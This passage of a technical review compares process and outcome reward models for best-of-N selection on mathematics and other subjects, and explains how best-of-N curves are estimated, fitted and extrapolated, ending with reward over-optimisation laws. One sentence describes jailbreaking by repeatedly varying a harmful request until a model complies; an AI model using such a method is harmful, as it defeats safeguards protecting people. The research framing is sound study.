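The small-scale experiment with 1 to 200 solutions per problem gives a fairer test. Lightman and colleagues used models with about 200 times less pretraining compute and trained three series of reward models that differed only in their labels. The large PRM supplied two of the three kinds. Assuming that it catches every error, the labels look like this:

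| Solution | Answer check | Outcome label from large PRM | Step labels from large PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | Right | Right | Every step right |
| Right answer, error in step 4 | Right | Wrong | Steps 1–3 right, step 4 wrong |
| Wrong answer, error in step 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Steps 1–3 right, step 4 wrong |

The middle column makes it possible to split the advantage of step labels into two parts. Let A be the accuracy of the resulting reward model. Then

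$$A_{\text{steps}} - A_{\text{answers}} = (A_{\text{steps}} - A_{\text{outcome}}) + (A_{\text{outcome}} - A_{\text{answers}}).$$

In the first bracket, the same judge passes or fails the same solutions, and the only difference is whether the reward model learns where the error is. The second bracket compares two judges that both give one label per solution, so it mostly reflects how much false positives hurt answer checking.

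Both parts were positive in best-of-500 selection, and step labels beat both kinds of outcome label at every training size. Lightman and colleagues think the large PRM's outcome labels are the more relevant baseline, but leave the choice to the reader. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the gain from step labels over the two kinds of outcome label is about 8%, equivalent to a roughly eightfold increase in training compute.

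This is the best evidence in the paper that the position of an error is useful information, but it depends on using a model as the labeller. The large PRM computes its judgements from the text in a single pass, so they may be easier for a smaller model of similar design to learn than human judgements, which are less consistent.

### Does the amount of supervision explain the disagreement?

Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their small-scale results, a little process supervision gives about the same accuracy as a lot of outcome supervision, and more process supervision gives higher accuracy than outcome supervision. The DeepMind experiment fits the first case, with 1,560 step-labelled solutions against about 683,000 answer-labelled ones. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as the DeepMind experiment.

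The explanation is reasonable but hard to confirm from these two papers. The DeepMind PRM started from an ORM, so its results don't show the effect of a small amount of process supervision on its own. MATH is also much harder than GSM8K, and the large OpenAI experiments used a more capable model. The small-scale results suggest that step labels can help without a large model. But neither team changed the problem set while holding the number of labels fixed, so difficulty could account for some of the disagreement.

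Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision reached similar error rates in the DeepMind study with less data, whereas Uesato and colleagues write that outcome supervision needed less labelling. These statements can both be true, because the PRM used far fewer annotated solutions than the ORM, but people had to annotate them. The claim about less labelling also refers to generators, which learn from a few tokens per question instead of a full solution.

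### The credit-assignment argument

Lightman and colleagues explain the benefit of labelling an error's position in terms of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused the result. With only a label on the final answer, the ORM has to infer this. On hard problems nearly every solution contains an error somewhere, so one more label of 0 adds little information.

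A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a share w of the solutions is wrong and that the first error is equally likely to be in any of T steps. An answer label then carries H_b(w) bits of information, where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, and labels up to the first error carry

$$H_b(w) + w\log_2 T.$$

For solutions with ten steps:

| Share of wrong solutions | Answer label | Step labels | Ratio |
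|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 2.66 bits | 2.7 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.46 bits | 7 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 3.37 bits | 42 |

The table supports the claim that step labels carry more information than outcome labels, especially on hard problems. But most of the extra information is about where errors occur, and picking a good answer may not require all of it, so accuracy need not rise in proportion.

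The early evidence is mixed. If credit assignment were the whole explanation, we might expect the PRM's lead to be concentrated on hard problems, and it wasn't. This is weak evidence, because what a PRM learns from hard training problems can also help it on easy test problems. The DeepMind ORM agreed with 85% of the human step labels, so it seems to have solved much of the credit-assignment problem from answer labels, but it learned from easy problems with only a few steps each.

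More recent experiments can separate a reward model's ability to locate errors from its ability to select answers. Fan and colleagues tested several reward models built from two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. SCAN, whose step labels come from rollouts, and ImplicitPRM, which derives step scores from answer labels, both used the ordinary version. The last two rows used a version that reasons at length before answering, first without further training and then after TIPS training on answer labels. For best-of-8, all the reward models chose from the same solutions to five sets of mathematics problems.

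| Reward model | Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Steps, from rollouts | 61.7 | 69.2% |
| ImplicitPRM | 197,000 answers | 41.5 | 68.8% |
| Reasoning model, untrained | None | 60.3 | 72.8% |
| Reasoning model with TIPS | 3,200 answers | 85.2 | 73.3% |

Majority voting scored 67.8%, and a perfect selector would have scored 78.1%. SCAN was 20 points better than ImplicitPRM at locating errors but only 0.4 points better at selection. TIPS raised the reasoning model's F1 by 25 points but its selection accuracy by only half a point. With eight samples, large improvements in locating errors barely improved selection accuracy. The results don't rule out a larger effect at N = 1,860, where a reward model has to reject a much larger number of convincing wrong answers.

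### A theoretical reply

The credit-assignment argument suggests that learning from outcomes should need much more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) examined this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing the next step. In their setting, the learner has n recorded attempts of H steps each, sees only the total reward of each attempt, and looks for step rewards that add up to the observed totals.

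Let J be the average true reward of a policy and Ĵ the average according to the learned step rewards. If the learner considers M candidate reward functions, including the true one, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|\hat J - J| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The symbol ≲ leaves out a constant. C measures how well the records cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often the policy takes a step in a situation to how often the records contain that step in that situation.

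C only has to measure coverage of single steps, even though errors in the learned rewards can cancel over a whole attempt. The learner might overrate the first half of each recorded attempt and underrate the second half by the same amount, and the totals would still match. The errors might no longer cancel if a new policy joined the first half of one attempt to the second half of another. The proof shows that these errors cannot do much harm if many attempts pass through the same intermediate situation. Their first and second halves then occur in different combinations, so large errors would already have shown up in some of the totals. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in H.

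Those factors may still be large in practice. To keep the bound fixed, n has to grow with the cube of H, so attempts with ten times as many steps would need a thousand times as much data. (Process supervision also needs more data for longer attempts, so this isn't the cost of outcome labels alone.)

A more serious difficulty is that language models rarely return to the same situation, because the situation is everything written so far. Two solutions share one only if they begin with exactly the same text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing learning from preferences, that at the level of tokens C essentially becomes a ratio for whole attempts. That ratio can grow exponentially with length, so the theorem is much weaker for language models.

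Best-of-N, however, avoids the exponential growth for a simpler reason. It can return a solution s only if s is among the N samples. If the generator writes s with probability π(s), then

$$P(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns } s) \;\le\; N\,\pi(s).$$

The ratio for whole solutions is therefore at most N, however long they are. So if the problems and the generator stay the same, a reward model's average squared error on the selected solutions is at most N times its average on ordinary samples. This guarantee is weak, because with scores between 0 and 1, an average squared error of 0.01 on ordinary samples allows any error on the selected ones when N = 100. But the limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, so concern about exponentially poor coverage is no reason to prefer step labels for best-of-N.

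A second theorem concerns step rewards that come from outcomes. Let v_t be the probability of eventual success after step t. Jia and colleagues prove that the change v_t − v_{t−1}, called the *advantage* of the step, is a safe reward for reinforcement learning, while rewarding v_t itself can lead to a bad policy. For best-of-N, adding up the advantages gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - v_{t-1}) = v_T - v_0.$$

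All samples for a question have the same v_0, so this total ranks them exactly as the final score v_T does. An ORM already supplies v_T, so splitting its score into steps and adding them up cannot improve selection.

*AutoPSV* (2024) instead uses such changes to label errors. It first trains a verifier on answer labels, then labels as the error the first step at which the verifier's confidence drops by more than a set proportion. Training on these new labels can change the ranking, but the labels are only as good as the first verifier's ability to locate errors. The method scored only 45.3 on ProcessBench when Fan and colleagues retrained it.

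### Fourteen subjects

Nearly all of this evidence is from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared ORMs and PRMs on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They tested two versions of each, one that only outputs scores and one that writes out a check before scoring.

In mathematics, the score-only process reward model (PRM) beat the score-only outcome reward model (ORM), as usual, and writing out a check improved both. Across the 14 subjects, the score-only ORM and PRM were about level, and the PRM that writes checks did worse. The ORM that writes checks did best overall and consistently beat the others.

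One reason they give is the length of the reasoning. A PRM has to make a judgement at every step, and a single false alarm can sink a correct solution. If a PRM wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of each other, a correct solution with 10 steps gets through unharmed 82% of the time, and one with 50 steps only 36% of the time. Long solutions also tend to contain mistakes that the generator later corrects, and a PRM that stops at the first mistake gives no credit for the correction. (In best-of-N the candidates compete only with other answers to the same question, so length matters less when they are all about equally long.)

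The other reason is noise in the step labels. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues had the human labels of PRM800K, but for the other subjects a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled the steps, while the ORM's labels still came from an answer key. When Lee and colleagues added artificial noise to the step labels in mathematics, the score-only PRM performed much worse, but the ORM that writes checks still performed well. The comparison across subjects therefore partly reflects the difference between doubtful step labels and reliable answer labels. Careful human step labels in law or medicine might give a different result, though they would be expensive.

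Noise also harms the PRM that writes checks through its training set, which keeps a written check only if its verdicts agree with the step labels up to the first error. If each verdict has a 97% chance of agreeing, a 10-step check is kept 74% of the time and a 40-step check 30% of the time, so long solutions are underrepresented. The ORM's checks need only one correct verdict. In mathematics, each training set had about 35,000 checks, but across the 14 subjects the ORM had 171,780 and the PRM 94,156.

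The measure also favours outcome labels, because rejecting an answer that is correct by luck doesn't raise a PRM's best-of-N accuracy. Such answers should be much more common on MMLU-Pro than in open-ended mathematics, since a random guess among ten options is right 10% of the time.

*ContextPRM* (2025) reports consistent gains in the non-mathematical subjects where earlier PRMs had struggled. It replaces step correctness with *contextual coherence*, which is roughly whether a step follows logically from the ones before it. Coherence may transfer better between subjects because judging it takes less specialised knowledge. But a coherent argument can rest on a false fact, which is a common cause of wrong answers in law and medicine.

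### Answer labels and step labels together

Answer labels are cheap and step labels are informative, so it makes sense to use both. Gan and colleagues (September 2026) compared ways of doing this in their MATH500 test with six generators, averaging each accuracy over N from 8 to 128.

One of the methods, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates for each step the probability h_t that the first error occurs there. The product of the terms 1 − h_t is then the probability that the whole solution has no errors. Ordinary CRM learns from step labels, but answer labels can also train it because the product predicts the outcome. Gan and colleagues made a second version that adds answer labels. Their own method, which uses break and repair probabilities, also learns from both kinds of label. OVM is Yu and colleagues' value model, trained on answer labels.

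One generator, a Qwen3-8B model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, behaved differently from the rest, so the table shows it separately. The last column shows averages calculated from the individual generators' results.

| Reward model | Labels | All six generators | DeepSeek-trained generator | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Steps | 69.1% | 46.0% | 73.7% |
| CRM | Steps | 72.1% | 52.1% | 76.1% |
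| CRM with answer labels | Both | 73.4% | 60.0% | 76.1% |
| OVM | Answers | 73.9% | 62.4% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Steps, much larger set | 74.1% | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| Gan and colleagues | Both | 74.4% | 63.3% | 76.6% |

Over all six generators, adding answer labels improves CRM from 72.1% to 73.4%, and the new method reaches 74.4%. These averages are weak evidence of steady progress from combining step and answer labels. OVM, which has no step labels, scores 73.9%, higher than CRM with both. CRM's improvement also comes entirely from one generator, since answer labels didn't change its average on the other five.

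With the DeepSeek-trained generator, the ordinary PRM did worse than the 51.6% expected from picking a sample at random. This fits the weakness Lee and colleagues described, since models of this kind often correct themselves and the labels in PRM800K stop at the first error.

Unfinished solutions may also explain some of the gap between reward models. An accuracy of 51.6% is strangely low for this generator, since plain Qwen3-8B scored 79.2%. If a length limit cut off many of its solutions before they reached an answer, some of the gap would reflect how well each reward model detects unfinished solutions, which it could easily learn to do from answer labels.

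The comparison between the two versions of CRM has a further weakness. Gan and colleagues state that the version with answer labels used the same base model, data and training settings as their own method, but they make no such statement about the version without them. Their ablation is cleaner, because it trains one design on each kind of label:

| Labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | F1 on ProcessBench |
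|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Answers only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to answer labels improves best-of-N by 0.2 points, which is far too small a gain to be meaningful on 500 problems. Combining the two kinds of label helps in beam search, where the reward model has to score unfinished solutions, and helps most in locating errors.

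The rows still differ in more than the kind of label. The step labels came from a fifth of PRM800K, and the answer labels came from AceMath-RM, a more recent collection whose makers had filtered out doubtful examples. Training used three answer-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. The larger number of answer labels doesn't seem to have mattered much for selection, since best-of-N accuracy stayed about the same when Gan and colleagues varied the ratio from 1:1 to 9:1. The quality and variety of the AceMath solutions might have mattered more. Testing that would require both kinds of label on the same solutions, as Lightman and colleagues had in their small-scale experiment, but with generators that correct their own mistakes.

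## How the curves are estimated and fitted

Many of the gaps between reward models are a point or less, so the method of turning scored answers into a curve matters. Researchers usually generate one pool of m answers per problem and use it for every N up to m, because generating N fresh answers for every value of N, and repeating this many times, would take a lot of compute.

### Every N from one pool

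Sort the m answers by rising score and imagine drawing N of them at random, without replacement. Best-of-N returns the i-th answer if the draw includes it and takes the other N − 1 from the i − 1 answers below it. This happens in C(i−1, N−1) of the C(m, N) possible draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimated accuracy is therefore

$$\hat S_N = \sum_{i=N}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{m}{N}}\, y_i ,$$

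where y_i is 1 if the i-th answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions with a web browser, gives this formula in an appendix, and Gao and colleagues used it for their best-of-N scores.

Take a pool of m = 4 answers whose correctness, in order of rising score, is 0, 1, 0, 1. With N = 2 there are six possible draws:

| Position i | Correct | Draws it wins | Weight |
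|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2/6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3/6 |

The estimate for N = 2 is 1/6 + 3/6 = 2/3. For the same four answers, the estimate is 1/2 for N = 1, 3/4 for N = 3 and 1 for N = 4.

The estimator is unbiased provided that the generator sampled the answers in the pool independently, because any N of them then have the same distribution as N fresh answers. The expected accuracy on each draw of N answers is therefore the true accuracy, and averaging over all draws doesn't change that expectation.

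Drawing with replacement gives 5/8 in the example instead of 2/3. Such a draw can repeat an answer, so it often contains fewer than N different answers and the estimate reflects a smaller N. The estimate is therefore too low on average when the curve is rising and too high when it is falling. This bias may still be acceptable if the variance drops enough, so *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares estimators of this kind by their total error.

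A similar estimator for coverage is 1 − C(m−c, N)/C(m, N), where c of the m answers are correct. It gives 5/6 in the example. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the sorted formula reduces to this one when the score only marks answers right or wrong. Substituting the observed success rate of 1/2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)² would give 3/4, but this method underestimates coverage on average.

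Tied scores can distort the estimate. Suppose answers 3 and 4 in the example have the same score. The result is 2/3 if the sorting program puts the correct one last, and 1/2 if it puts the wrong one last. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) averages the weights within each tied group, which gives 7/12. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gets the same result by counting. If E answers score no higher than the tied group and L score lower, the group has the top score in C(E, N) − C(L, N) draws, which are divided equally among its members.

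The score used to pick the winner should not also be used to measure its quality. Shah and Li explain that with a noisy judge, the highest observed score can rise with N even when all the answers are equally good. For 16 such answers and normally distributed noise, the winner's score is on average 1.77 standard deviations too high. Their remedy is to score every answer K times, select the winner using K − 1 of the scores and evaluate it on the remaining one, holding out each score in turn.

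The reward model in *WebGPT* made systematic errors instead of random ones, so the researchers evaluated the winning answers with a second reward model trained on separate data. This second model predicted human preferences well up to N = 64, but they expected it to be too optimistic at larger N. In mathematics, checking answers against an answer key avoids most of this problem.

### Noise as N approaches the pool size

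The highest-scoring answer in the pool has weight N/m, so large values of N put most of the weight on very few answers. A standard way to count them is the effective number, 1/Σw², where w stands for the weights. It equals m when all the weights are equal, and it is close to 2m/N − 1 when N is large. Lightman and colleagues had 1,860 solutions per problem, for which it works out as follows:

| N | Weight of the top answer | Effective number of answers |
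|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | about 350 |
| 100 | 5% | 36 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 2.7 |
| 1,860 | 100% | 1 |

At N = 1,860 there is only one possible draw, so each problem contributes a 0 or a 1. Averaging over problems reduces the resulting noise. If the selected answer had an even chance of being correct on each of 500 problems, the standard error from this noise would be 2.2 points at N = 1,860 and 0.4 points at N = 100.

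A shaded band based on many random subsamples of the pool can show the variance. When N is close to m, the subsamples are nearly identical, so the band misleadingly shrinks towards zero where the estimate is least reliable. It is safer to stop the curve well before N = m or generate a larger pool.

The band also leaves out the variation between problems. Shah and Li recommend treating each problem, with its whole pool, as one independent unit. If the estimates for P problems have standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is s/√P. For a comparison of two selectors, s should be the standard deviation of the per-problem differences between them.

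### N, log N and the divergence coordinate

Researchers plot these estimates against N, against log N, or against a coordinate that measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the generator's usual ones. The axis has a large effect on how a curve looks. The reward model Skywork Qwen3-8B gained about three quarters of a point per doubling between N = 32 and N = 8,192. Steady gains of this kind make a straight line against log N. Against N, half of the improvement would fit into the first 6% of the axis, and the curve would look as if it had levelled off. (Slopes depend on the axis too, which is the difficulty with the 2.6-fold estimate for active learning.)

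The third coordinate is the KL divergence of best-of-N from the generator. Let u be the share of the generator's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N answers falls below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's u has density Nu^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density under best-of-N:

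$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| N | log N | Divergence coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.62 |
| 8,192 | 9.01 | 8.01 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 |

Above N = 100, the KL divergence is almost exactly log N − 1, so plotting against it instead of log N noticeably changes the shape of the curve only at small N. Gao and colleagues use the square root of the KL divergence.

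The derivation assumes that the generator practically never writes the same answer twice and that scores do not tie. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better one almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula gives 3.62 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N.

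If no full solution has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With δ equal to one in a million, this bound is 0.02 at N = 100 but 134 at N = 8,192, which is too large to be useful. Long solutions rarely repeat word for word, but short ones may. The formula also overstates the shift in final answers, because different solutions can reach the same answer. If a quarter of the generator's solutions end in 147, a selector that always returns 147 shifts the final answers by only log 4, or 1.39.

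This makes little practical difference to a plot of best-of-N alone. The coordinate depends only on N, so using it just relabels the axis, and a fitted curve still predicts accuracy at each N. Treating the coordinate as a measured divergence becomes a problem when comparing best-of-N with another method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against comparing different methods on this scale.

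### Averaging over problems changes the shape

Averaging over problems can turn the exponential fall in failures under perfect selection into a power law. If p is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N\,dp = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

| N | Failure on a problem with p = 0.5 | Average failure with uniform p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
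| 100 | practically zero | 1.0% |

At N = 100, more than 99% of the remaining failures come from problems with p below 0.05.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used this effect to explain Brown and colleagues' finding that the negative logarithm of average coverage is roughly aN^(−b). A density of p that behaves like p^(b−1) near zero is enough to produce this power law, and they proved that under mild conditions it is also necessary. A power law in the average therefore implies a particular distribution of very hard problems.

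The data fit this account. On 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem, but as a power law when averaged across problems. The same pattern held for jailbreaking, in which an attacker repeatedly varies a harmful request until a model complies. Llama 3 8B was an exception because its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests had succeeded within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the fall in the average.

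This also gives a way to forecast coverage at large N from fewer samples:

1. Sample each problem a moderate number of times and count the successes.
2. Fit a flexible distribution of p to these counts. A problem with no successes in 100 attempts might have p = 0.005 or p = 0.00001, so the fit only has to match the share of problems that fall in this lowest group.
3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution for any N of interest.

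The usual alternative fits a straight line to the measured coverage on logarithmic axes. On synthetic data with a known exponent b, the new method had about a tenth of the relative error, or needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling for the same error. On the real data, the two methods broadly agreed when both used every sample, which is reassuring but doesn't test the forecasts. Below the lowest measurable p, the estimated distribution depends entirely on its assumed shape. If some problems have p = 0, coverage will stay below 100% whatever the fit predicts.

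Averaging can also produce a false plateau. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001. Average coverage is 50% at N = 10 and 55% at N = 100, so it seems to be levelling off, but it then climbs to 82% at N = 1,000 and almost 100% at N = 10,000.

Schaeffer and colleagues studied coverage, so their theorem doesn't directly apply to selection with a reward model. Yano and colleagues show that, even on a single problem, the error with an imperfect selector can fall only as a power of N. A power law in a best-of-N curve could therefore come from the mix of problems, the reward model or both.

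### Comparing candidate functions

Once they have the points, researchers try several functions and report how well each one fits. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (y_j - \hat y_j)^2}{\sum_j (y_j - \bar y)^2},$$

where y_j are the measured values, ŷ_j the fitted ones and ȳ the average of the measured values. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than a flat line at the average. An extra free parameter can never lower the best possible R² on the same points, so a fair comparison gives each function the same number. With ten parameters a polynomial can pass through any ten points exactly and predict nothing.

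In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward each reached over a range of N. They then fitted a + b·f(M) to these peak rewards for ten such models, using four choices of f, including √(log M) and log M. For their smallest reward models, R² was 0.992 with √(log M) and 0.990 with log M.

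A difference of 0.002 in R² is weak evidence for choosing between √(log M) and log M. If the truth were exactly a + b√(log M), measured without noise at ten values of M evenly spaced in √(log M) over the same range, a straight line in log M would still have an R² of 0.998. Almost any two functions that rise smoothly and bend only slightly look alike over a limited range, and the noise in real measurements can easily be larger than the difference between them. In fact, log M fitted better for the smallest reward models when their training labels were noisy.

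The choice of curve matters more outside the measured range. In the noise-free example, the log M line overestimates the reward gained by going from 300,000 to 300 million comparisons by about 30%.

A paired test compares the errors of two fits on the same items, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Aouad and colleagues ran such tests, correcting for multiple comparisons. The tests rejected M and √M in every setting. There was no significant difference between log M and √(log M) for the smallest reward models, but the tests favoured √(log M) for both larger sizes when the labels were free of noise. Some of the p-values are as small as 10^(−30), so the tests presumably count the 128 evaluation prompts as items, not the ten reward models. If so, the results support conclusions about these particular reward models but don't show how another training run would turn out.

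A fit of accuracy against N has a further weakness, because all its points usually come from the same pools. The estimates at N and 2N rely on many of the same top-scoring answers. If those answers are about equally likely to be correct and the pool is much larger than N, the sampling errors at N₁ and N₂ have correlation

$$\frac{2\sqrt{N_1N_2}}{N_1+N_2}.$$

The correlation between the estimates at N and 2N is 0.94, and between those at N and 10N it is still 0.57. A curve measured at fourteen doublings therefore contains much less information than fourteen separate experiments. Its smoothness is partly a product of the method, and standard errors that treat the points as independent will be too small.

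Held-out points test a curve more strictly than the points used to fit it, especially if they lie beyond the fitted range. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N function after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well in a later experiment up to N = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence than a high R² on the original points. Their extrapolations of the proxy reward were too low. The proxy reward looked almost like a straight line in their coordinate, but a straight line did not fit it well.

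### Beyond the measured range

Accuracy cannot exceed coverage, which is at most 100%, but many fitted functions have no upper limit. The invented reward model with equal spreads for correct and wrong answers had an accuracy of 29% at N = 10 and 52% at N = 100. A straight line in log N through these two points predicts 75% at N = 1,000, fairly close to the true 71%. At N = 10,000 it predicts 98%, while the true value is 83%, and at N = 100,000 it predicts 121%. Fitting the log-odds of accuracy would keep predictions below 100%, though they could still be wrong.

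A more serious problem is that a reward model may rank answers badly only at the very top of its scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, consider two reward models that are equally accurate at every score level except in the top share δ of answers. Their best-of-N accuracies can differ by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^N .$$

If δ is 1 in 10,000, this is one percentage point at N = 100 and 63 points at N = 10,000. The two would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that stops at N = 100, even if one collapses at larger N. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool can prove that a curve keeps rising beyond the pool's size.

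In one of their simulations, for example, they added random errors to each answer's true quality, using a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than a bell curve. Best-of-N kept improving up to N = 512, the largest value they tried. With errors of this kind, the quality of the selected answer must eventually fall back to that of a randomly chosen one, but the measured curve showed no sign of this decline.

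Apparent peaks can be just as misleading. In the same simulations, several curves with another type of error (Laplace) peaked before N = 512, but these peaks were noise on a plateau, since in theory such curves have no true peak. Gui and colleagues therefore accept a decline only if a 95% interval for the drop from the peak to the last point lies above zero. The interval is *simultaneous*, meaning it accounts for their choosing the peak after seeing the whole curve. One reward model on MATH500 peaked at N = 64 and lost 0.5 points by N = 256, but the interval for the drop ran from −1.2 to 2.2 points, so the drop was not evidence of over-optimisation.

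Choosing the best N on the evaluation set overstates the accuracy at that N, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be one with an upward error. Gui and colleagues avoid this by choosing N on half of the prompts and measuring the result on the other half. Aouad and colleagues choose N on the same 128 prompts from which they report the peak reward, but the overstatement should be modest because estimates at neighbouring values of N are strongly correlated. Their largest N, 8,192, also equals the number of responses per prompt, so the last point on each curve depends on only one response for each prompt.

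Generating more answers doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Two reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points can rank the top answers differently, and measuring how much they differ requires repeated training. Aouad and colleagues used the same starting point for noisy and noise-free labels and added training prompts in one fixed order. This makes comparisons between their conditions cleaner, but an unusual starting point or an unlucky order could shift many points of a fitted curve together, and neither R² nor a test across prompts would detect the shift.

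## Laws that combine labelled data and sample count

The best N for a team with 10,000 labelled comparisons probably depends on how good a reward model those labels can produce. A law covering both the number of labels and N would help the team decide whether to spend more on labels or on sampling. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found a formula for the effect of N and looked at how its coefficients change with data. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for both quantities in September 2026. Both groups used graded rewards on general instructions, where one answer can be slightly better than another. In mathematics an answer is either right or wrong, so these laws may not apply there.

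### Measuring gold reward with a larger model

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote two answers to each prompt, and they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They set the generator's average reward to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above average.

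The gold model in such experiments is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The largest proxy here is half the size of the gold model, so it imitates reality less closely.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters made these choices:

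| N | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score rises with N, but the gold score falls and then recovers. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, so Gao and colleagues fitted their law to averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes a mistake in the table, where it scores the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge.

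### The best-of-N law and its peak

Let K be the divergence coordinate, log N − (N − 1)/N, and let d be its square root. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The derivative, α − 2βd, is zero at the peak, so

$$d^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

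(A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the location of the peak and not its height.)

Because d grows so slowly with N, a small change in β moves the best N a long way. With α = 1 and three invented values of β:

| β | d at the peak | Best N | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
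| 0.15 | 3.3 | about 180,000 | 1.67 |

Missing the best N is less costly than the table might suggest. As a share of its maximum, the reward is

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^{*})} = 1-\left(1-\frac{d}{d^{*}}\right)^2,$$

so half the peak distance already gives 75% of the gain. With β = 0.25, that takes only 6 samples instead of 150. Overshooting to 1,000 samples loses less than 5% of the peak gain, and the gain wouldn't disappear entirely until N was about 24 million.

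What do the two coefficients measure? Gao and colleagues relate them to two versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both Gaussian. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

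points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This kind of noise slows the rise, which lowers α, but can never make the gold reward fall.

They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving them higher scores even when extra length no longer helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the same explanation for declines in best-of-N performance.

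For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d). They note that it probably fails for very small changes to the generator, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxy grew, which Gao and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak reward for proxies of different sizes.

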